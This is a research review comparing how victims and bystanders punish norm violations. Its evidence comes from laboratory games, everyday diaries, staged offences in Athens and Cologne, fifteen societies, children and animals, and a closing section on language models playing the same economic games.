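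The scans are more useful where they match a pattern in people's choices. Zinchenko reports that Stallen and colleagues used a computational model to separate the decision to punish from the severity of the punishment. Victims and bystanders did not differ in their willingness to punish, but victims punished more severely. Civai and colleagues also distinguished between the two decisions. They found that the insula was only marginally more active when people decided whether to respond, while the amygdala, a region involved in negative emotion, was more active when they decided how much to spend. They suggest that a preference for equality prompts people to respond and that emotion determines how much they spend.

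That would explain why cooperators in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma punished equally often in both roles but spent two and a half times as much when they were the victims. This explanation is uncertain, because the participants Civai and colleagues scanned punished more often when they were the victims.

### A personal stake without a personal gain

Self-interest, in the sense of expecting to earn more later, does not explain one-shot punishment. In experiments by Crockett and colleagues, victims paid to punish someone they would not meet again and who, in some games, would never know about it. Another kind of self-interest, the wish to look principled to the experimenter, could account for some of the spending, but it does not obviously explain why victims would want more retribution than bystanders.

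A personal stake seems to make people more punitive, and anger is the most likely reason. Victims are more aroused than bystanders when they refuse unfair offers, and they want more retribution when the payoffs are the same. But no one has shown that the arousal makes them spend more on punishment. Victims may instead feel more entitled to punish than bystanders who disapprove just as strongly, which would produce the same gap without any difference in anger.

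The evolutionary account of punishment also makes anger and self-interest more compatible as explanations. If people get angry at those who harm them because retaliation was once beneficial, then self-interest explains why they have this anger, which in turn explains how much victims spend on punishment.

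## Evidence from daily life, other societies, children and animals

The punishers in the laboratory games were mostly students, and the offenders could neither identify them nor retaliate. A commuter who tells a stranger to pick up his litter has no such protection. To find out how far the results apply outside the laboratory, researchers have collected diaries of everyday offences, staged offences in railway stations, run the games in villages on five continents and watched how children and chimpanzees treat offenders.

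### Two weeks of ordinary offences

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, recruited 257 Dutch adults aged 18 to 75. At seven every evening for two weeks, participants received a text message with a link to a short survey. The survey asked whether anyone had done something that day that affected them personally and that they thought was wrong, and then whether they had seen or heard of such an act affecting someone else. The act could be serious or trivial, such as a fight in the street or a friend's lie. Participants completed 2,888 surveys, about 80% of those sent, and described 1,468 violations, 901 against themselves and 567 against other people.

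Participants rated how strongly they had felt like intervening physically, arguing with the offender, spreading negative information about him and excluding him from their company. They then reported what they had actually done. They told someone else about the offence in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided him in 35%. Molho and colleagues count all three as punishment. They call confrontation *direct* and the other two *indirect*, because an offender who isn't there has less chance to retaliate.

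Victims and observers reported similar urges to punish, but victims acted on them more often. The odds of confronting the offender (the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it) were about 2.9 times as high for victims as for observers. Given the overall rate of 35%, this means roughly 44% of victims and 21% of observers confronted the offender. Victims and observers differed less in indirect punishment, for which the odds were about 1.5 times as high for victims.

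In the laboratory, victims and bystanders punish about equally often and differ mainly in how much they spend, whereas in the diaries they differ in how often they punish. This may be because an experimenter charges both roles the same fee, but outside the laboratory a bystander who speaks up risks the same quarrel as the victim and gains less if the offender behaves better afterwards. Other results from the diaries fit this explanation. Participants were more likely to confront offenders when they had more influence over the situation than the offender did, and when they valued the offender, which Molho and colleagues measured by asking how much money they would give up so that the offender could receive €10. When they thought an act was especially wrong, they confronted the offender less and gossiped about him or avoided him more.

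The diaries therefore support the deterrence explanation that one-shot games rule out, since people usually have to go on living or working with whoever wrongs them.

The comparison between victims and observers is rough, however, because they were reacting to different offences. Participants had not been present at 500 of the 1,468 violations. If most of those were offences against other people, many observers could not have confronted anyone on the spot. Offences against oneself may also come more often from partners and colleagues, whom people value and therefore confront. Molho and colleagues partly address this by looking separately at offences by strangers, as in the laboratory games. Confrontation was much rarer in the cases that resembled a bystander game.

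The finding about urges also needs some caution, because the reported statistical test appears to compare the pattern across the four kinds of response, not their overall strength. Victims may therefore have felt somewhat more punitive than bystanders overall.

### Staged offences in Athens and Cologne

Staging an offence lets researchers decide what happens and who sees it. For *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) had their team break two norms 300 times in the main subway station in Athens. In half the cases, a team member walking up the left side of an escalator, which passengers leave free for people in a hurry, stopped and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. In the other half, a team member dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor in front of a single passenger.

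The person on the escalator is a victim, though he loses only a few seconds. The passenger in the corridor is close to being a bystander, because he loses only a share in a clean station. On the escalator, 29 of 150 people (19.3%) insisted that the offender move, while in the corridor 6 of 150 (4%) objected to the litter. The difference would have been larger if Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had applied the same standard to both. On the escalator, they counted only people who asked again after the team member ignored their first request, which excluded eight people who asked once and gave up.

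Victims punished almost five times as often as bystanders, but the two offences broke different norms, so this doesn't show how much more often victims would punish the same violation. When the researchers described the scenes to another 150 passengers, 91% said the litter would bother them quite a lot or a lot, compared with 45% for the blocked escalator. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that passengers expect more trouble from a litterer, because everyone knows the rule against littering and a person who breaks it openly probably doesn't care what others think. Someone who blocks an escalator may not know the custom. Among passengers who would be bothered but would not step in, 72% gave fear of retaliation as a reason when asked about the litter, and 45% when asked about the escalator.

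Most of the people who had insisted on the escalator gave reasons other than self-interest. The team interviewed 23 of the 29, and 17 objected to the violation itself or wanted the offender to behave better in future. Only five gave being in a hurry as their sole reason.

People in the station punished in 12% of cases, but Athenians are not unusually tolerant. In an earlier public goods experiment in the laboratory, 89% of participants in Athens paid to punish, compared with 83% in Zurich. The surveyed passengers overestimated how likely they were to confront an offender, especially as bystanders. For the escalator, 29% said they would, about one and a half times the actual rate. For the litter, 19% said so, nearly five times the actual rate. Studies that ask people to imagine being a bystander may therefore make the gap between victims and bystanders look smaller than it is.

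In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach studied only bystanders this time, at the two largest railway stations in Cologne. They compared confronting an offender with withholding help from him. Drama students dropped a coffee cup on the platform, and in some cases the offender then dropped a bag of books, so that a bystander could punish him by not helping. Bystanders used both kinds of punishment, and they confronted offenders less often when they could withhold help.

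*The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, from NYU Abu Dhabi, reports that bystanders were nearly five times as likely to reprimand women who littered as men who littered, but punished the men by not helping them. About 26% of bystanders confronted the women, which implies that only 5% or 6% confronted the men, close to the rate at which people confronted litterers in Athens. Fear of retaliation would produce this pattern, but the Athens team found no such difference between male and female offenders.

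A second Cologne experiment, described in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016), varied how bad the offence was. A woman dropped either a coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish near each of 404 passengers who were standing alone. In half the trials, she dropped her books 10 to 15 seconds later.

| Passenger's response | Coffee cup | Large bag |
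|---|---|---|
| Confronted the offender, when she dropped no books | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Confronted the offender, when she also dropped books | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Helped her pick up the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

In the earlier experiment, 42.9% of passengers helped someone who dropped books but had not littered. About three in ten passengers therefore seem to have withheld help they would otherwise have given, more than the one in five who confronted the offender. Refusing to help saves effort and provokes nobody, so bystanders punish more readily when punishing is easy and safe.

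Passengers didn't punish the larger offence, dropping the bag, more than dropping the cup, although others said in surveys that it bothered them more and deserved a stronger reprimand. Based on laboratory results, Balafoutas and colleagues had expected about 58% of passengers to confront the woman who dropped the bag. Fear of retaliation may again be the reason. Among people who would be bothered but would not punish, 54% mentioned retaliation for the cup and 67% for the bag. A point of punishment in the laboratory costs the same whatever the offender did, but confronting someone on a platform seems riskier when the offence is worse.

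The anger account predicts that the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment grows with the size of the offence. But if fear rises along with anger, punishment can stay the same for larger offences. The Cologne experiments had no victims, so they can't show whether victims' punishment also stays the same.

Field experiments involve real offences and real risks, but they rarely expose victims and bystanders to the same offence. A queue would come closer to doing so, because someone who pushes in moves everybody behind him back a place and doesn't delay the people ahead. The victims behind him and the bystanders ahead face the same offender and the same risk, though the bystanders may not notice him or may feel that it isn't their place to object.

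### The same games in fifteen societies

Anthropologists and economists have also run the laboratory games outside universities. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) studied 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, Siberian hunters and fishers, and residents of Missouri. The sum to be divided in each game was a day's local wage, so that the money mattered about equally everywhere.

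An ultimatum game measured victims' punishment. A dictator game with a third player measured bystanders' punishment. The third player received half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of it to take 30% of the sum being divided from the dictator. Both games used the strategy method.

In every population, people punished more often as the division became less equal. The amount of punishment varied enormously.

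| | Victims refusing an offer of 10% | Bystanders punishing a dictator who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All populations together | 56.5% | About two-thirds |
| Least punitive populations | Under 15% in five populations | About 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza |
| Most punitive populations | Over 60% in four populations | Over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya |

Henrich and colleagues also found that differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in victims' thresholds for punishing and 38% of the variation in bystanders' thresholds. Age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth by themselves explained 16% for victims and 11% for bystanders. Bystanders' punishment therefore depends on where people live at least as much as victims' punishment does.

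Populations also ranked differently as victims and as bystanders. The Tsimane rarely punished in either role. The Hadza were among the least punitive bystanders, but victims in at least five other populations refused less often than Hadza victims did. The gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment probably differs in size between societies, so the estimate from Zurich and Heidelberg may not apply elsewhere.

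Subtracting one column of the table from the other would be misleading because the columns refer to different offences and because punishing the same division costs different amounts in the two games. The next table shows these costs for a sum of 100.

| Recipient's share | Victim pays | Proposer loses | Victim's ratio | Bystander pays | Dictator loses | Bystander's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
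| 0 | 0 | 100 | Free | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 10 | 30 | 3 |

Punishment is therefore a better bargain for the victim when the division is very unfair, and for the bystander when it is mildly unfair. A victim who refuses 10 is also left with only a small fee for turning up, while a bystander who punishes still has 40. Refusing leaves the victim and the proposer with equal amounts, but a bystander who can take only 30 from the dictator usually cannot achieve equality.

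Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game doesn't always punish anyone. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people turned down offers of more than half, and they did so more often as the offers became more generous. In two populations, about half or more refused an offer of the entire sum. Henrich and colleagues doubt that these people misunderstood the game. The proposer had kept nothing, so refusing hurt only the person who refused, and the game must therefore measure something besides the wish to punish.

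The experiment shows that punishment by bystanders is not limited to students in rich countries. Populations in which bystanders tolerated less inequality also tended to give more in a dictator game without punishment. Henrich and colleagues had predicted this link from models in which punishing and sharing develop together, but a correlation across 14 populations cannot show that either causes the other.

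### Children

Bystander punishment starts early in life. *Moral Duty and Equalisation Concerns Motivate Children's Third-Party Punishment* (Arini, Wiggs and Kenward, 2021) reviews experiments in which eight-month-old infants preferred characters who punished an antisocial individual over characters who helped one. Toddlers of 19 months chose to punish such an individual rather than help.

Other researchers have used dictator games with a child as the bystander. In the United States and Canada, children became more likely to punish an unfair dictator between the ages of about three and eight. Some punished even when they had to give up something to do so. In an experiment in Germany, seven- and eleven-year-olds punished more severely than adults. These findings may be compatible, because the North American experiments measured how many children punished, not how severely. More children may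 punish as they grow older while each of them punishes less harshly.

Arini and colleagues found that punishment became less severe with age in experiments with 152 British children aged 5 to 11. The children first played a spaceship game in a team with the experimenter, then refereed what they believed were other people's online matches. Some players shared out gems unfairly, and others refused to protect a teammate under attack. For each offence, the children could fine or ban the player and decide how harshly, without giving up anything themselves.

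Older children generally punished less severely. Children tended to fine unfair players instead of banning them, probably because a fine makes the players' holdings more equal. For disloyal players, they showed no consistent preference between the two punishments. Children punished just as severely with an audience as without one, which counts against the idea that they were punishing to look good.

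Most children said they didn't enjoy punishing, and those who thought the punishment was real said this more often than those who thought they were pretending. Arini and colleagues conclude that the children were not seeking retribution, and probably punished to deter further offences or because they felt they ought to. The evidence against retribution is weak, because a person can want an offender to suffer without enjoying causing the suffering. Adults in the Zurich experiment with hidden punishment also paid for retribution while denying that it motivated them.

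Neither the referees nor the bystanders in the dictator games were ever victims, so these experiments show when bystander punishment develops but not how it compares with victims' punishment. In adults, retribution accounts for much of the difference between the roles. If Arini and colleagues are right that young bystanders care little about retribution, a child who punished in both roles might show a similar difference, but testing this would require using the same offence in both.

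Preschoolers also resemble adults in preferring to restore a victim's loss over punishing the offender, according to other work that Arini and colleagues cite.

### Chimpanzees and other animals

Animals of several species retaliate against individuals that harm them, but bystander punishment seems to be unique to humans, according to Arini and colleagues. They cite a 2012 paper by Riedl, Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in which chimpanzees retaliated against a thief that stole their food but did not punish one that stole from another chimpanzee.

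That is the widest possible gap between victims and bystanders, and it fits the evolutionary account of retaliation. It also suggests that people's willingness to punish for strangers needs an explanation specific to humans, such as norms that communities pass on. But one experiment on stolen food cannot show that chimpanzees never punish as bystanders, because they may not regard theft from another chimpanzee as an offence.

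Observers in the wild and in zoos have seen behavior that looks more like bystander punishment. Andrews and colleagues list reports of chimpanzees protesting and intervening when others attacked infants of their own group. Captive chimpanzees also looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of adults fighting, though this may reflect surprise rather than disapproval. Older African elephant bulls restrain aggressive younger males.

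Andrews and colleagues call these only potential norms, because it is unclear whether individuals regularly suffer for breaking the pattern. It is also hard to show that the animal stepping in has no stake of its own, because the infant may be a relative and a fight may disturb the whole group.

The same difficulty arises with insects. In several species of bee, wasp and ant, workers police one another to prevent egg-laying. A worker that lays eggs harms no single victim, but all its nestmates depend on the same colony, so they are more like the other members of a group with a free-rider than like true bystanders.

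## How offenders and onlookers judge the two kinds of punisher

Suppose the cheated trader and the passer-by both tell other shoppers about the gravel in the merchant's rice. Shoppers may think the trader is just angry about his loss. The passer-by lost nothing, so his complaint is a better sign that people in this market disapprove of such tricks. Punishment can therefore change the behavior of onlookers as well as the offender, and its effect may depend on who punishes.

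In an invented example, a newcomer thinks a community is equally likely to condemn or accept an 80/20 split. Victims punish the split 70% of the time in communities that condemn it and 50% of the time in communities that accept it, because they resent the loss either way. Bystanders punish it 60% of the time in communities that condemn it and 10% of the time in communities that accept it. Seeing a victim punish raises the newcomer's confidence that the community condemns the split from 50% to only 58% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). Seeing a bystander punish raises it to 86% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)).

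A bystander's punishment is better evidence than a victim's only if bystanders rarely punish for other reasons. If bystanders punished 30% of the time where people accept the split, the newcomer's confidence would rise to only 67%. Some bystanders in Heidelberg punished strangers without knowing what the strangers had done, so onlookers who trust bystanders completely trust them too much.

### What onlookers conclude about the norm

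*The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) tested whether onlookers draw this distinction. The study separated beliefs about what most people do (the *descriptive norm*) from beliefs about what most people approve of (the *injunctive norm*).

In the first experiment, 122 undergraduates at Zhejiang University read about a dictator who had given away 20 of his 100 points. They then read a message to him: "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half the students believed the recipient had written it, and the other half believed a bystander had. After ten minutes of unrelated questions, the students estimated how much other students would give in a dictator game and how much others would think it right to give. Finally, they played the game themselves, anonymously and with no risk of punishment.

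In the second experiment, 120 first-year students learned about an earlier game in which a punisher could pay 1 yuan to take 3 yuan from a dictator who had kept 8 yuan out of 10. Chen and colleagues told one group that most recipients had punished such dictators, and the other group that most bystanders had. The students then decided how many of 10 lottery tickets to give to someone else.

| Average | Points out of 100, after punishment by a victim / bystander | Tickets out of 10, after punishment by a victim / bystander |
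|---|---|---|
| What students thought others would give | 25.6 / 29.3 | 3.5 / 4.0 |
| What students thought others would approve of | 28.0 / 31.9 | 3.2 / 3.8 |
| What students gave | 31.5 / 37.1 | 4.1 / 4.6 |

All six differences favor the bystander and are statistically significant, though some barely. They are moderate, between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, but with about 60 students in each group, the true differences could be much smaller.

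Chen and colleagues also ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the first experiment, beliefs about what others would give accounted for 3.6 of the 5.6 extra points that students shared after a bystander's message. In the second, they accounted for about a quarter of the difference. Students apparently learned from the bystander that selfishness was both wrong and unusual, but their beliefs about what others would approve of did not significantly predict sharing in either experiment.

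The evidence for mediation is weaker than the evidence for the effect on sharing, because Chen and colleagues could randomly assign the source of the punishment but not students' beliefs. Generous people may expect others to be generous, which would produce the same correlation. The experiments also had no group that read about an unpunished dictator, so they cannot show whether bystanders' punishment made students more generous or victims' punishment made them less so.

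Chen and colleagues also did not ask the students why they thought the punisher had acted. Other researchers have asked onlookers what they think of punishers, with mixed results. *The Evaluation of Second- and Third-Party Punishers* (Mifune, Li and Okuda, 2020) reports two studies with 234 undergraduates. Punishers made a good impression in a game where they were bystanders, but not in a public goods game, where they were victims themselves. But when Mifune and colleagues kept the public goods game and varied only whether the punisher had taken part in it, neither kind of punisher made a good impression. The bystander's good reputation may therefore depend partly on the game.

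*The Reputation of Punishers Depends on Situations* describes two online surveys in Japan, each with about 400 people, on hypothetical games. Respondents saw victims who punished as more competitive and less cooperative than victims who did not, however severe the punishment was. They saw bystanders who punished as less competitive if the punishment restored a fair outcome. Onlookers seem to view a bystander's punishment favorably only if it is proportionate.

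### When the punisher has something to gain

If onlookers trust bystanders because bystanders have nothing to gain, they should find a bystander's punishment less persuasive when he has a stake. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, predict that how people respond to punishment depends on the motives they attribute to the punisher, and that those attributions depend on whether he can benefit.

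Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, tested this online with 883 people in Britain, in groups of three. Player B chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and a selfish one that paid £12 each to him and one other player but only £6 to the third. Before B chose, Player A could impose a fee on the selfish project that would take £2 from each of the two players who gained from it. In one version, the selfish project paid A £6, so the fee might protect his own earnings. In the other, it paid Player C £6 and A £12, so the fee could only cost A money.

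B's payoffs were the same in both versions. He earned more from the selfish project even after the fee, so a purely selfish B would choose it either way. Each B said what he would do with the fee and without it.

| | Fee protects A himself | Fee protects C |
|---|---|---|
| A imposes the fee | 48.6% | 24.5% |
| B chooses the equal project when there is no fee | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| B chooses the equal project when there is a fee | 47.9% | 55.4% |
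| B chooses the equal project only when there is no fee | 13.4% | 4.1% |

The fee made B more cooperative only when it protected someone other than A. When it protected A, about as many people switched to the selfish project as switched away from it.

Nosenzo and colleagues also asked the people who would play as C, before they knew their role, how appropriate others would find each project. They rated the equal project more appropriate than the selfish one in every case. When A was protecting himself, the fee reduced the gap between the ratings from 1.76 to 0.62 on a five-point scale. When A was protecting C, it increased the gap from 1.11 to 1.41. Onlookers and potential offenders therefore reacted similarly.

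However, Player A is not a true bystander in either version. When the selfish project harms C, A profits from it, and if he imposes no fee he may seem to approve. With no fee, onlookers expected only 30% of Bs to choose the equal project when C was at risk, compared with 42% when A was. With a fee, cooperation differed by only 7.5 percentage points between the versions, which could easily be due to chance with about 145 Bs in each. Much of the effect may therefore come from what people conclude when A could protect someone and doesn't.

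Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave some bystanders a stake by paying them to punish. In an experiment with 950 participants, a dictator could keep $20 or split it equally, and a bystander could then take $5 or $10 from him. Dictators shared less when the bystander would receive a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. An unpaid bystander, who had no stake, made no significant difference to sharing.

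In a repeated version with 668 participants, paid bystanders punished 72% of dictators who kept everything and 23% of those who shared. Unpaid bystanders punished 51% and 8%. If an onlooker thinks a dictator is equally likely to have kept everything or shared, and then learns that a bystander punished him, the onlooker can be 86% sure that he kept everything if the bystander was unpaid (51 / 59), but only 76% sure if the bystander was paid (72 / 95). People discounted punishment more heavily than this in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao 2013), where those who knew that an enforcer could profit from punishing no longer saw the punishment as a sign that anyone had broken a norm.

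Deterrence cannot explain why dictators shared less with paid bystanders. If each punishment took $10, a dictator facing a paid bystander would earn $5.10 more on average by keeping everything than by sharing, and one facing an unpaid bystander would earn $5.70 more. Selfishness was therefore slightly less profitable with paid bystanders, yet more dictators were selfish. Dictators facing a paid punisher shared less from the first round, before they had seen how he behaved. In another experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to punish every selfish dictator and no fair one. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap in sharing between dictators facing paid and unpaid punishers did not shrink.

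### What offenders think of their punisher

The dictators and the Bs were deciding whether to break a norm. People who have already broken it and lost money for it may see the punisher differently. In *Severity over source*, Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026) asked such people why they thought they had lost the money. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

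In Twardawski and colleagues' online game, 251 participants could steal up to 15 points from another player. Either the victim or an observer, chosen at random, might then learn of the theft and could spend up to 7 points on punishment, with each point taking 3 from the thief. The victim started with 38 points and the observer with 23, so a theft of 15 points left them with equal amounts. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, stole nothing or escaped punishment, the researchers analyzed 174 thieves, 96 punished by victims and 78 by observers.

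The thieves rated how much various motives explained the punishment. The table gives the estimated change in each rating, in standard deviations, when the punisher is an observer rather than the victim, and when the punishment is one standard deviation more severe. Each estimate holds the other factor and the amount stolen constant.

| Motive attributed to the punisher | Observer instead of victim | More severe punishment |
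|---|---|---|
| Wanting to hurt the thief | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| Regaining power or self-esteem | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Improving their own reputation | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Helping the group or the relationship | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Only the estimates of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.45 are statistically significant. Thieves suspected victims and observers equally of wanting to hurt them, but were more likely to think an observer was trying to look good, a motive that some critics of the bystander games also suspect. Twardawski and colleagues had expected thieves to see victims as more vengeful and observers as more public-spirited. The estimate for public-spirited motives is imprecise and compatible with a moderate advantage for observers, but the estimate for wanting to hurt the thief makes a large difference unlikely.

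Thieves judged the punisher's motives mainly by how much they lost. Those who thought the punisher wanted to hurt them felt worse, were less willing to make up with him and gave less to an unrelated person afterwards. These are correlations, so people who react badly to punishment may be quicker to suspect malice.

Offenders may still see victims as more vindictive than observers, because victims usually punish more. In this experiment, victims spent an average of 2.40 points on punishment and observers 2.05, a difference too small to matter much. The effect could be larger where the gap is as wide as in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma.

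After the game, the thieves divided money between themselves and a stranger. With the severity of punishment and the amount stolen held constant, thieves punished by an observer were 0.40 standard deviations less generous than those punished by their victim. The effect on Chen and colleagues' onlookers was about as large, but in the opposite direction. A thief may accept that he and his victim are now even, but resent an outsider who steps in. Twardawski and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replication.

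Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis (2023) let offenders retaliate and reached a different conclusion in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*. When punishment made payoffs equal, offenders were 66.3% more likely to retaliate against a victim than against a third party who had imposed the same punishment. Survey respondents also thought victims were much more likely than third parties to have ulterior motives.

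The two results do not necessarily conflict. The survey respondents were onlookers, and the offenders' retaliation is not a direct measure of the motives they suspected. Someone willing to take money from a victim may also be more willing to hurt him again. In the Japanese surveys, punishment that equalized payoffs made a bystander look better, whereas the punishment of thieves varied in severity and often did not equalize payoffs. Many thieves may not have thought they had broken a norm, since they rated the immorality of their act at 2.7 on a six-point scale. Those who thought it more immoral were also more likely to think the punisher had good intentions.

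Bystanders who punish are only partly protected from retaliation. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) reports that many people retaliated when a third party punished them, and that the threat of retaliation made third parties much less willing to punish.

### Courts and juries

Courts exclude judges and jurors who have a stake in a case, partly because a person with something to gain may misjudge the facts. Another reason is that the public can take a disinterested verdict as a statement of what the community condemns, because revenge and profit are less plausible explanations for it. The experiments moderately support this second reason for onlookers and for people who have not yet offended. The support is clearer when bystanders are compared with enforcers who profit than when they are compared with victims. It is weaker for offenders already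 facing punishment, who may retaliate less against a bystander than against a victim, but there is no good evidence that they think the bystander's motives are better.

People may also choose punishers poorly. Alam and Rai asked 399 recipients to pick the kind of punisher that would make dictators share the most. More of them chose a paid bystander (42.5%) than an unpaid one (24.5%) or none (33%), but those who chose paid, severe punishers earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

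Limits on whom an enforcer can punish may reduce the damage. When Alam and Rai allowed bystanders to punish only dictators who had kept everything, paying the bystanders no longer noticeably reduced sharing. How an enforcer communicates also matters to offenders. In four studies with 1,189 participants, reported in *Making sense of punishment* (de Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer, 2023), offenders who received a respectful explanation were more likely to think the punisher wanted to repair their relationship with the group, and less likely to suspect malice or self-interest.

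## Language models placed in the victim's and the bystander's role

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Researchers can make one play an economic game by describing the game in a written instruction, called a *prompt*, and recording which option the model picks. They can repeat this hundreds of times at little expense. But the points are imaginary, so a model that uses points to punish gives up nothing it could have spent.

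Most of these experiments put models in only one of the two roles. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested both, and nine of its ten models punished more often as bystanders than as victims. But the bystanders saw a different offence from the one the victims suffered, so the results do not strictly compare how the two roles punish the same violation.

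### Ten models in both roles

Li and Shirado tested two models from each of five families: OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other is a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps first. An earlier experiment had found that people cooperate more when they decide quickly, and Li and Shirado wanted to know whether reasoning makes language models more selfish too. They did not set out to compare victims with bystanders.

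In the victim's game, the model and a partner start with 100 points each. Each can give the other 50 points, which double when transferred. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not, so the model now has 50 points and the partner 200. The model can then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing.

In the bystander's game, the model and two other participants, B and C, start with 100 points each. B takes points from C, so that B gains 30 and C loses 50. The model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B, or do nothing. In both games, punishment removes five points for each point the model gives up.

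Each model played each game 100 times. The gap is the victim's rate minus the bystander's, in percentage points.

| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% | −85 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% | −55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% | −7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% | −21 |
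| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 97% | −5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 100% | −26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96% | 100% | −4 |
| Qwen3-30B with extended thinking (reasoning) | 57% | 59% | −2 |

No model punished more often as the victim than as the bystander. On average, the ten models punished 68% of the time as victims and 89% as bystanders, but OpenAI's two models account for much of that difference. Without them, the averages are 83% and 92%. The gaps for GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking are too large to be due to chance, but each of the five gaps between 2 and 7 points could be.

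A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times than like a hundred people. They show how consistently the model responds to one wording, but no number of runs can show whether it would respond the same way to a slightly different description of the game.

The models could choose only one size of fine, so the experiment could not detect differences in how much they would spend on punishment, which is where most of the gap between human victims and bystanders lies. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both roles, but it might have spent twice as much in one role as in the other if it could have chosen the amount. Seven of the ten models punished in at least 95% of their runs as bystanders, which also left little room for their rates to be higher as victims.

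Reasoning reduced punishment by victims in all five model families. It reduced punishment by bystanders in three families and slightly increased it in the other two. The comparison is clearest for Claude and Qwen, where the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, Claude punished less as a victim (74% instead of 92%) but no less as a bystander, and Qwen punished much less in both roles. Li and Shirado regard the reasoning models as favoring their own payoff. That would explain o1's and Qwen's results, but not why DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking paid in every run to punish someone who had stolen from a stranger.

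The researchers also put each model in the victim's role in the ultimatum game and asked for the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. GPT-4o's average was 10, consistent with its leniency as a victim in the other game. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average was 9, although it had punished the ungenerous partner in all 100 runs of the other game. Refusing an offer of 10 would have removed 9 of the other player's points for each point Gemini gave up, compared with 5 in the other game. A model's severity as a victim evidently depends a good deal on the game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, varied the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a person or another AI, and also found large differences between models. Some were almost purely self-interested, while others behaved more like people.

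### Two different offences

The full prompts, which Li and Shirado published with an earlier version of the paper, differ between the two games in more than the role.

| | Victim's game | Bystander's game |
|---|---|---|
| What the offender did | Kept 50 points instead of giving them | Took points from C |
| Victim's loss, according to the prompt | 50 | 50 |
| Offender's gain, according to the prompt | 100 | 30 |
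| Offender's points before and after the fine | 200, then 170 | 130, then 100 |
| Model's points before paying | 50 | 100 |
| Who can punish | Both players | Only the model |

The fine of 30 takes back everything the thief gained, but less than a third of the partner's stated gain of 100. The 100 is somewhat misleading, because it is the model's own gift after doubling, which the partner would have received whatever he did. He gained 50 points by keeping them instead of giving, so the fine still leaves him 20 points better off than if he had given.

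This difference alone could produce a reversed gap. A model that pays for a fine only when the fine cancels the offender's whole gain would punish the thief every time and the partner never, a gap of −100. It would do the same if the roles were swapped. A model could have learned a preference like this from human writing, since people in the Japanese surveys thought better of a bystander's punishment when it restored a fair outcome.

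Theft is also easier to condemn than a failure to give. Nobody had promised the 50 points, and a partner who keeps them may only be cautious, since both players chose without knowing what the other would do. The theft also lowers the total by 20 points, because C loses 50 and B gains 30, whereas the model's gift raised it by 50. A model that judges by total points would therefore count a loss in the theft game but not in the other.

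The two punishers' situations also differ. The 6-point fee is 12% of the victim's remaining points but 6% of the bystander's. The victim's partner can also impose a penalty, so the victim may lose another 30 points. In both prompts, future interaction is uncertain, which matters more to the victim, who might meet the same partner again. That possibility could lead the victim to punish as a deterrent or to let the matter go.

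Some of the differences should have made victims harsher. When the model is the victim, its partner ends up four times as rich as it is, but when it is the bystander, the thief is only 30 points ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, punishing cuts the offender's lead over the punisher by 24 points in both games, at a cost of 6. The victim therefore punishes if 24α > 6, or α > 0.25. The bystander gives each comparison half weight, and punishing also shrinks his lead over C by 6 points, so he punishes if 12α + 3β > 6, or α + β/4 > 0.5. Because β cannot exceed α, anyone who punishes as a bystander here would also punish as a victim. Inequity aversion therefore can't explain the reversed gap, whatever α and β a model's choices imply.

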